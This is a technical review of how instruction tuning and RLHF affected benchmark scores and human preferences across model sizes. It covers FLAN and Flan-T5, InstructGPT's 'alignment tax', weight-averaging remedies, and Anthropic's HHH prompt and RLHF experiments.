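In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) tuned T5 and Google's decoder-only PaLM on 1,836 tasks. Of these, 1,554 came from the Super-Natural Instructions collection, 193 from BigScience's prompts, and 80 from a mixture of FLAN's tasks and new dialogue and programming tasks. The other nine were chain-of-thought datasets, in which example answers give the reasoning before the result.

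Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, list scores for these models before and after tuning. They repeated the Flan-T5 tuning themselves, so those rows may differ slightly from the original results. The average in the table covers MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters), mathematical and commonsense reasoning, and question answering.

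| Base model | Parameters | MMLU before | MMLU after | Average before | Average after | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 80M | 26.7 | 28.7 | 26.3 | 28.7 | 2.4 |
| T5 | 250M | 25.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 7.7 |
| T5 | 780M | 25.1 | 44.7 | 25.7 | 42.0 | 16.3 |
| T5 | 3B | 25.3 | 50.3 | 25.9 | 48.0 | 22.1 |
| T5 | 11B | 26.1 | 52.6 | 27.7 | 51.7 | 24.0 |
| PaLM | 8B | 24.3 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 47.5 | 20.4 |
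| PaLM | 62B | 55.1 | 59.6 | 51.0 | 57.6 | 6.6 |
| PaLM | 540B | 71.3 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 70.3 | 4.1 |

PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model gains 20 points, about three times as much as the 62-billion-parameter model. This is nearly the reverse of FLAN's pattern.

The tests account for part of the difference. Apart from question answering, these are few-shot scores, so the prompts gave the base models worked examples too. A large base model can learn a lot about the task from those examples, which leaves less for tuning to add. FLAN's comparison of model sizes, by contrast, was zero-shot. The reasoning and question-answering sets were also in the tuning data, so only MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard test transfer.

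On those two, PaLM 8B gained 25 points and 5.6 points respectively. The first gain looks so large because the base model scored no better than random guessing. A model can have learned many of the answers and still score 25% if it can't match them to the lettered options, and tuning on many other tasks with fixed options would help with that. We can't tell from the table how much of the 25 points comes from this. Tuning also didn't make up for a smaller base model. T5 with 11 billion parameters scores 52.6% on MMLU after tuning, less than PaLM 62B scored without any.

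Zhou and colleagues mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only one or two for each token. These models gained more than ordinary ones. The largest model's average score rose from 18.4 to 63.6, overtaking the tuned PaLM 62B with about a third of the computation per token. A lower starting point explains much of the larger gain. A mixture-of-experts model that used as much computation per token as the 11-billion-parameter T5 gained 36.4 points, compared with T5's 24.0, but ended only 2.5 points ahead. Before tuning, it scored 0.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, while T5 scored 29.5%. Only exact matches count, so the zero probably means that the model never gave answers in the expected form.

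### What mattered in the tuning data

According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, a news report on Chung and colleagues' paper, performance jumped when the number of tuning tasks went from none to 282, then rose little up to 1,836. Longpre and colleagues found a steadier rise when they tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,873 tasks, with MMLU scores growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. The two findings can be reconciled, because logarithmic growth would also look like levelling off. Going from one task to 282 takes about eight doublings, while going from 282 to 1,836 takes fewer than three.

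Google's capacity explanation for FLAN's loss implies that adding tuning tasks should lower a small model's scores on new tasks. This experiment comes close to the missing test of that explanation. Only the smallest T5, with 80 million parameters, did best on MMLU with fewer than the full number of tasks. The 250-million-parameter version was still improving at the full number. Scores on the tasks in the tuning data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, most of all in the smaller models. FLAN's small models had shown the opposite pattern, gaining on the tuning tasks and losing on new ones.

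Longpre and colleagues also removed one component of the new data at a time. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored on the two held-out benchmarks. The last two rows are for the model tuned on older collections.

| Tuning data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
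| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| FLAN's data of 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| BigScience's prompts | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |

They put most emphasis on mixing zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts in the tuning data. They had expected that training on prompts with examples would make a model, especially a small one, worse at prompts without them. Instead, making as little as 5% of the prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot scores, and the best results came with anything from 10% to 90%. Leaving few-shot prompts out lowered MMLU scores by 3 points zero-shot and by almost 14 few-shot, though it raised the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard by 1.4 points.

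The reversed tasks mattered more for zero-shot MMLU, where the score fell by 8.6 points without them. They turn one dataset into two tasks, which seems to help a model with new tasks even when it has already been tuned on more than a thousand. They did not improve zero-shot scores on the tuning tasks.

The nine chain-of-thought datasets are a tiny part of the collection, but removing them lowered the few-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard from 35.2% to 12.0% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Including them also helped when the model answered directly.

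### What moved the size threshold

Small decoder-only models can gain from instruction tuning. PaLM 8B and BLOOM are evidence of this, and so is a comparison by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* They pretrained decoder-only and encoder-decoder models at five sizes on the same 1.6 trillion tokens, then tuned them on the Flan Collection. The zero-shot average of the decoder-only models rose from 21.1 to 30.0 at 150 million parameters and from 31.1 to 58.3 at 8 billion. The average of the encoder-decoder models rose from 18.1 to 31.2 and from 20.0 to 59.7 at the corresponding sizes. With examples in the prompt, which help the base model, the 8-billion-parameter decoder-only model still gained almost 16 points.

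Some of the tests in this average were in the tuning data, and Zhang and colleagues report the best result for each tuned model. Neither seems likely to explain a gain of 27 points, but we can't tell from the average how much of the gain carried over to new types of task.

The comparison of collections at 3 billion parameters shows that better data raised the scores of small models. It is less clear that better data turned a loss into a gain, because FLAN's own data had already lifted T5 well above chance on MMLU. But that result comes from an encoder-decoder model and a test unlike FLAN's, and nobody has published the corresponding result for a decoder-only model of 8 billion parameters.

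The quality of the base model affects the quality of the tuned one. In tests by Sutawika and colleagues, a tuned T5-type model with 13 billion parameters beat the tuned BLOOM, which has 176 billion. They credit its architecture, its masked pretraining and its longer pretraining (a trillion tokens against BLOOM's 366 billion), but can't separate the effects of the three. Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters also outscored OPT-IML, a decoder-only model with 175 billion, on MMLU. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML's tuning tasks are also in the Flan Collection, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap.

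But a weak or briefly pretrained base model doesn't seem to make tuning harmful. Wang and colleagues' decoder-only model improved with tuning after 168 billion tokens of pretraining. FLAN's full-sized base model was pretrained on 2.49 trillion. If Google pretrained the smaller versions on a similar amount, too little pretraining text probably isn't why tuning made them worse.

The tuning procedure has had less attention. T0 and the tuned BLOOM models processed about 13 billion tokens of tuning text, and Zhou and colleagues' settings for Flan-T5 give about the same total. FLAN's tuning used at most 246 million tokens, roughly a fiftieth of that, so too much tuning text alone does not explain why its small models got worse. FLAN's models took more steps than Wang and colleagues' models, 30,000 against 10,000, and each step used less than a hundredth as much text. Updates based on so few examples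 are noisier, which might have harmed small models more than large ones.

Two other details could have protected the later models. The T0 and BLOOM teams chose among checkpoints by validation score, while FLAN's results come from the final checkpoint. Wang and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, significantly improved performance on new tasks, perhaps because models otherwise learn the tuning tasks too narrowly.

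The prompts given to the base models complicate all of these comparisons. FLAN's small models scored below base models whose prompts were in a format they could use, while T0 and BLOOM gained over base models whose prompts had left them near chance. The second test by Wang and colleagues suggests that prompts are not the whole explanation, but its datasets and base model differed from Google's.

To separate these factors, someone would have to tune either FLAN's 8-billion-parameter base model on the newer data or PaLM 8B with FLAN's original data and procedure. They would then have to score the tuned model and its base model on FLAN's held-out tasks, using the same prompts for both. Google has not released the 2021 FLAN models, so outsiders can't run the first experiment.

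## InstructGPT: better liked by users, worse on some benchmarks

FLAN, T0 and the Flan models were trained on academic datasets and tested on others of the same kind. OpenAI instead tuned GPT-3 on the sort of requests its customers were sending, and asked people which answers they preferred. People liked the resulting model, InstructGPT, much better than GPT-3 at every size. On several benchmarks, though, it scored lower than the GPT-3 model it was tuned from.

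### Three steps of training

OpenAI tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the training prompts came from customers trying earlier tuned versions in OpenAI's web interface. Customers had seldom given the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors wrote the first prompts.

For the first step, SFT, the contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained the models on this set for 16 passes. The models began to overfit after one pass. Their loss on unseen examples rose, meaning they got worse at predicting the contractors' answers, but people still liked the models' own answers better after more passes.

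In the second step, the contractors ranked model answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these rankings. It used the same reward model for language models of all three sizes because a 175-billion-parameter version was less stable in training.

The third step was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The language model generated 256,000 answers to prompts from a set of 31,000, and PPO adjusted it after every 512 answers to raise the reward minus the KL penalty. PPO started from an SFT model that had less training, only two passes over the examples, with some pretraining text mixed in.

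### What the raters preferred

Raters compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's in 85% of cases. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for part of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added more.

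OpenAI also gave GPT-3 a fixed prefix of examples to put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they used the reward model to choose the best one. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with this prefix. Measured from 50%, which would mean no preference, the prefix removed two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead.

Results were similar with raters who had produced no training data, and with prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, which suit that model better. Single judgments are noisy, since two contractors agreed on which of two answers was better only about 73% of the time, but the lead is too large to depend on a few of them.

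The customers were new, but their requests were of the same kinds as those in training, so this was not a test of held-out tasks. Some of the prompts also contained examples. The paper offers only a few hand-picked cases of transfer to new kinds of request. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT also wrote the story, but mostly in English. More than 96% of its tuning data was in English.

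### GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's and T0's data

OpenAI also tuned two copies of the largest GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN's data and the other on about a million from T0's, which allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of tuning. For each copy, it used the checkpoint with the highest reward model score, so overtraining is unlikely to have hurt the results. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix.

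Reinforcement learning is only part of the reason. Like the FLAN and T0 versions, OpenAI's SFT model learned from example answers, and it used far fewer of them. Yet the FLAN version won only 30% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 version 27%, so the data must matter a great deal.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to what customers ask for. Classification and question answering, which dominate public datasets because a program can score them, made up about 18% of the requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also say that public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

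The comparison also favored InstructGPT, since its training prompts and the test prompts came from the same source. OpenAI's table of benchmark scores leaves out the FLAN and T0 versions, so we don't know whether they would have beaten InstructGPT on the kind of test their training data resembles.

### Does the alignment tax shrink with size?

Ouyang and colleagues call the losses on public benchmarks an "alignment tax" and name SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation as the main cases. The next table gives zero-shot scores for these and two other tests. PPO is the model after plain reinforcement learning. PPO-ptx, which OpenAI calls InstructGPT, was trained with an added pretraining term.

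SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about passages, and their F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Translation uses BLEU, and the last three tests use rank classification.

| Test | Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1.3B | 52.0 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| | 6B | 58.7 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 47.2 |
| | 175B | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
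| DROP | 1.3B | 17.7 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| | 6B | 20.0 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| | 175B | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 1.3B | 30.7 | 25.6 | 19.9 | 25.8 |
| | 6B | 35.0 | 33.3 | 25.2 | 30.4 |
| | 175B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 1.3B | 54.9 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 55.2 |
| | 6B | 67.3 | 67.2 | 64.6 | 69.0 |
| | 175B | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 1.3B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
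| | 6B | 61.7 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 65.7 |
| | 175B | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SST (sentiment) | 1.3B | 59.2 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| | 6B | 61.6 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 90.1 |
| | 175B | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |

Plain PPO lowers scores on the two reading tests more as model size increases. On SQuADv2, scores fall by about 7 points for the smallest model, 11 for the middle one and 21 for the largest. On DROP, they fall by about 3, 8 and 14 points. Translation scores also fall most at 175 billion parameters, while HellaSwag scores fall by 3 to 4 points at every size.

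The other stages show different patterns. As models get larger, the drop in score from SFT shrinks from 15 points to 7 on SQuADv2 but grows from 4 to 12 on DROP. With the pretraining term, translation scores drop by about 5 points at every size. OpenAI's results therefore don't support the general claim that larger models lose less. At Anthropic, by contrast, RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

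Only the RTE results in the table resemble FLAN's pattern, with plain PPO lowering the smallest model's score by 5 points and raising the larger two models' scores by 9 and 14. But RTE has only 277 questions, and GPT-3's score drops from the 6-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter one. On SST, the gain is largest in the small models.

Each result comes from a single model. OpenAI tried only two learning rates for PPO at 175 billion parameters and a wider range at the smaller sizes, so the largest model's benchmark losses may be worse than they had to be. The SFT column also isn't a valid baseline for the PPO column, because PPO started from SFT models that had less training.

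### What the pretraining term repaired

PPO-ptx adds one term to the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises:

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before, and $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is GPT-3's pretraining text. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

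Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler approach, didn't work. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell considerably. A likely reason is that the KL penalty covers only answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term directly protects what the model does with other kinds of text.

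The term had little effect on raters' preferences. For the largest model, it turned the loss on HellaSwag into a small gain. It also recovered most of that model's loss on SQuADv2 and about two-thirds of its loss on translation, but only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. It left the smaller models' zero-shot reading scores almost unchanged or slightly lower.

With examples in the prompt, the largest InstructGPT scores 69.9 on SQuADv2, against 69.8 for GPT-3, and the gap on DROP narrows from 12 points to 2. So InstructGPT could still do the reading tests nearly as well as GPT-3, but was worse at giving the expected kind of answer without examples. Training with plain PPO did more harm. Even with examples, the resulting model trails GPT-3 by 18 points on SQuADv2, 7 on DROP and 13 on translation.

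The pretraining term also reduced truthfulness, mainly in the smallest model. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that tend to elicit common myths. Human raters found the tuned models more truthful and informative than GPT-3, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

OpenAI also used trained models to grade the answers to a prompt that contained six example questions, so this was not a zero-shot test. The share of answers that were both true and informative was as follows.

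| Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| 6B | 19% | 57% | 46% |
| 175B | 25% | 75% | 69% |

The exception doesn't appear in the automatic grades unless only truth is counted, in which case the smallest InstructGPT scores 30% and GPT-3 31%. But in those grades the smallest model gained 33 points without the pretraining term and only 9 with it, which suggests that the term caused the exception. Perhaps predicting web text again brought back some of the web's misconceptions, and a small model was less able to keep them out of its answers, though OpenAI didn't test this.

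### Why preference and accuracy part

"Better zero-shot" can mean that people prefer a model's answers or that it gets more benchmark questions right. InstructGPT's 85% measures preference, while the gains of FLAN and T0 are in benchmark accuracy. One can change without the other. For example, RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score.

The customers' requests differ from the benchmarks in both their tasks and their prompts. OpenAI's benchmark prompts gave GPT-3 a cue that a plain instruction lacks, such as a last line with "Answer:" and a blank, so tuning had less to add.

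Scoring also differs. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." A person would call that correct and perhaps prefer the full sentence. But only 3 of its 12 words are in the reference. If every word counts, precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so

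$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

instead of 1. A habit that raters like can thus lower a score even when the model knows the answer. This fits the recovery on the reading tests when examples show how short an answer should be. It can't explain plain PPO's loss on HellaSwag, where the model only ranks given endings.

Training on raters' preferences can also give a model habits that make its answers less useful. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began by saying that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges partly because they told the raters to reward humility.

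Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to work out what reward models favour. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with simple hand-written rewards and checked whether the score from a strong reward model rose too. Rewarding length alone raised that score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, after which it fell. For open questions, the best formula rewarded long, relevant answers without repetition. For questions with a definite answer, it ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer.

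Kim and Seo report that separating the two kinds improved preference scores with little alignment tax. They measured preference with a reward model trained on AI feedback, so the formula may not match what people want. Still, their result suggests that a tax could arise when most of the training requests are open-ended, because a model may then learn to give long answers to questions that need short ones.

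### Later ways to reduce the tax

OpenAI's remedy needs the pretraining text, which most developers of open models don't publish. Averaging weights avoids this. If $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF and $\theta_1$ the model after it, the average is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It requires no further training.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model with public pretraining data. As the reward rose during RLHF, scores on reading and translation fell, while those on commonsense questions rose and then fell. Averaging gave a better balance of reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. It also beat OpenAI's approach of mixing in pretraining text on commonsense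 and translation, but not on reading. The researchers mixed in at most about 0.1% of the pretraining data, which may not have covered many of the abilities they wanted to preserve.

They then let the ratio differ between the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, but none came at the expense of another. However, the tax is measured relative to the SFT model, so it excludes any loss between the base model and SFT.

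Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the tuned model's weights with those of the base model, using a variant that interpolates along an arc. The table shows results for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The prompts include five examples for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and none for GPQA (graduate-level science) or IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Higher ToxiGen scores mean greater safety.

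| Weight on the tuned model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 34.7 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 33.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 33.6 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At a weight of 0.4, the averaged model beats both original models on MMLU-Pro, and scores change smoothly at nearby weights, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. It is also less overconfident than the tuned model, but it follows instructions only about half as well and loses nearly all of the safety gain. At 0.9 it keeps the instruction following but still loses 28 points on ToxiGen. For an assistant, that is a lot to lose for a gain of less than two points on MMLU-Pro.

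Safety training can impose a tax of its own on a model that already follows instructions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to prevent it during training. They use small sets of general questions to find the directions in which a change to the weights would most affect general ability. They then remove from each safety update $g$ the part that lies along those directions:

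$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions. To first order, the remaining update leaves the loss on the general questions unchanged. The next table compares this with other remedies on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after SFT and DPO on safety data. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
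|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| With projected updates | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

Projection keeps the safety gain and almost all of the instruction following, though MMLU falls by three points. The choice between projection and averaging is less clear on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where safety training lowered IFEval from 67.3 to 43.3. Averaging raised it to 62.1 and projection to 57.7, but projection scored higher on StrongReject, at 94.5 compared with 83.3.

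## Anthropic's models: losses at small sizes, gains at 13 and 52 billion parameters

Anthropic published its first experiments of this kind in 2021 and 2022. They covered seven model sizes, compared with OpenAI's three, and showed the effect of size more clearly. On average across seven benchmarks, RLHF lowered zero-shot scores for the small models and raised them for the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

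### A prompt instead of training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They call it the HHH prompt, for "helpful, honest, and harmless". Two of the researchers wrote it before the team had put together its tests, so they did not tailor the prompt to those tests.

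The models are decoder-only networks with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic pretrained each one on 400 billion tokens from the same mixture, about a tenth of it Python code, so differences in pretraining text can't explain differences between sizes.

Model size mattered most on two coding tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs. The model gets the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and must write the rest. For these tests Anthropic used versions of its models trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Python. With the HHH prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. Askell and colleagues suppose that the prompt confuses small models.

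But the runs with the prompt also presented the problem as a request from a human and began the assistant's reply with an assurance that it had tested the function and knew it to be correct. A large model may write better code after such a sentence, because tested code is more often correct in the text it learned from. Some of the gain could come from that sentence rather than from the 14 conversations.

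On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear relation to model size. The formatting of the passages affected scores much more than the prompt did. The models did far worse on the official version of the test, which has odd spacing and no capital letters, than on a cleaned-up one.

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up room in the input and costs computation at every request. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. It minimises

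$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is zero when the trained model, without the prompt, gives every next token the same probability as the original model gives it with the prompt.

This differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on those numbers learns to count but doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

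To train all seven sizes, the team recorded the 50 next tokens that the prompted 52-billion-parameter model rated most probable at each position. The small models therefore learned to imitate the large model's response to the prompt, not their own. On Lambada, distillation reduced performance about as little as the prompt did, and the reduction again showed no clear relation to model size. When the models had to continue toxic text, both the prompt and distillation made the output less toxic, and the effect became larger from about 12 billion parameters.

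### RLHF without demonstrations

Bai, Jones and colleagues then applied RLHF to the same seven models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic started reinforcement learning from the context-distilled models, without first training them on answers written by contractors, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

The feedback came from crowdworkers who talked with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. In one set of conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The dataset used in most of the experiments has about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

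Anthropic's reward models, which it calls preference models, had up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for OpenAI's. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train its language models on 137,000 prompts from the conversations and 369,000 written by a language model. The weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty was only 0.001. The divergence was usually below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1. A response whose reward is 0.1 higher has only a 52.5% chance of being preferred, and Bai and colleagues think the penalty may have been unnecessary. They also did not mix in pretraining text, which OpenAI had used to limit its losses. Neither the KL penalty nor pretraining text can therefore explain why the large models kept their benchmark scores.

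### Results on seven benchmarks

Bai and colleagues compared the RLHF models with the plain base models, so the differences include the effect of context distillation. Mean zero-shot accuracy fell for the small models and rose for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter ones. With worked examples in the prompt, the two larger models scored about the same as their base models. The paper presents the scores as graphs, and the next table gives the direction of the zero-shot change for each test.

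| Test | Task | Options listed in the prompt? | RLHF at 13B and 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | Yes | Gain |
| ARC-Easy | School science | Yes | Gain |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | Yes | Gain |
| OpenBookQA | Science | Yes | Gain |
| HellaSwag | Choose the continuation | No | Gain |
| Lambada | Give the last word of a passage | No options | Gain |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | No options | No gain |

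Bai and colleagues call the improvements modest. TriviaQA, the exception, is the only one of the seven that requires the model to supply a fact with no options to choose from. Training on conversation may have made the model less likely to give a bare answer, or it may have made some facts harder to recall, but the scores don't show which.

Anthropic's reinforcement learning raised HellaSwag scores at 13 and 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI's plain reinforcement learning lowered them even at 175 billion. Large models therefore do not always gain, even on the same test. The two companies used different feedback, starting points and prompts.

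*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sums up Anthropic's result as a loss for models below about 10 billion parameters and a gain at 13 and 52 billion. But Anthropic tested no models between 2.7 and 13 billion, so the switch from loss to gain could come anywhere in that range. In Google's FLAN experiment, it came between 8 and 68 billion.

Small models also tended to become unstable during RLHF, and Anthropic trained the larger ones for longer. Too much RLHF is therefore unlikely to explain the small models' losses, but the extra training may explain some of the large models' advantage. The small models did learn something from RLHF, because crowdworkers liked their responses better afterwards. As with the smallest InstructGPT model, people preferred the responses after training even though benchmark scores fell.

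On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, RLHF helped only large models, and it helped them more as they grew.

### Why unchanged few-shot scores matter

Worked examples mostly show a model the form of an answer, not its content, as with FLAN's base model on TriviaQA. If RLHF had taught the large models new facts or better reasoning, they should have scored higher both with and without examples.

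Suppose a base model has learned the answers to 60% of the questions on a test. It gives 75% of those answers without examples in the prompt, for a score of 45%, and 95% of them with examples, for a score of 57%. If RLHF raises the 75% to 90% and adds no knowledge, the zero-shot score rises to 54% and the few-shot score stays at 57%. If RLHF instead raises the share of learned answers from 60% to 70%, the few-shot score rises too, to 66.5%. Anthropic's results look like the first case, in which only the zero-shot score rises.

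This inference is not certain, because an unchanged mean can hide gains on some tests and losses on others. The RLHF models were also trained on dialogues, which are unlike long lists of examples, and this mismatch could have lowered their few-shot scores. Nor does the inference apply to all tuning. FLAN scored far higher than its base model on OpenBookQA even when both were given examples, so Google's supervised training on many tasks must have done more there than make the task clear to the model.

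Another of Anthropic's experiments supports the same conclusion. The team had the context-distilled 52-billion-parameter model write 64 responses to each prompt and showed crowdworkers only the one that the preference model scored highest. Very roughly, the best RLHF models did about as well as these selected responses or better. Choosing among a model's responses doesn't make the model more capable, so the context-distilled model could already produce much of what crowdworkers liked about RLHF. Bai and colleagues caution that the models in this comparison came from different stages of the project.

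They also found a regularity in the training runs. For much of the training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Their explanation is that the model changes little. If $\delta$ is the size of a small change in its probabilities, then

$$\Delta r \propto \delta, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} \propto \delta^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta r \propto \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

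where $\Delta r$ is the gain in reward. The divergence has no term in $\delta$ itself because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Bai and colleagues ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours, a question they call subtle and "perhaps ill-defined". They suggest using the straight part of the curve to define the second case. This is a conjecture, and nothing in the derivation rules out a small change in probabilities that amounts to a new skill.

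### Code models

The crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any programming, so code is a good test of whether the effects of RLHF carry over to other tasks. The team applied the usual conversational RLHF to the models with extra Python training and tested them on HumanEval. RLHF again lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. The results omit the 3-billion-parameter model because its training would not stabilise.

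For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled programs is correct, for $k$ from 1 to 100. RLHF makes a model's output less varied, which could raise its score at $k = 1$ but lower it at $k = 100$. For a fair comparison, they tried ten sampling settings for each model and used the best one at each $k$. The RLHF model scored higher at every $k$.

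A gain at $k = 100$ may look like a new ability, but it needn't be one. If the chance of a correct program on one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in $k = 100$ attempts. Raising $p$ to four in a thousand increases that chance to 33%.

The HHH prompt, which includes a couple of coding examples, raised the base code model's score slightly more than RLHF did. Because the prompt changes no weights, this is evidence against the idea that RLHF taught the model to program better. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes models write worse code, the RLHF models did no better than the models they started from.

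### Listing the answer options

Some of the benchmark curves rise suddenly with model size, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the researchers' own prompts. In four of the seven tests, the prompt includes lettered answer choices. Bai and colleagues found that this format tends to help large models and harm small ones, which gives the curves an "arguably misleading" appearance of sudden learning.

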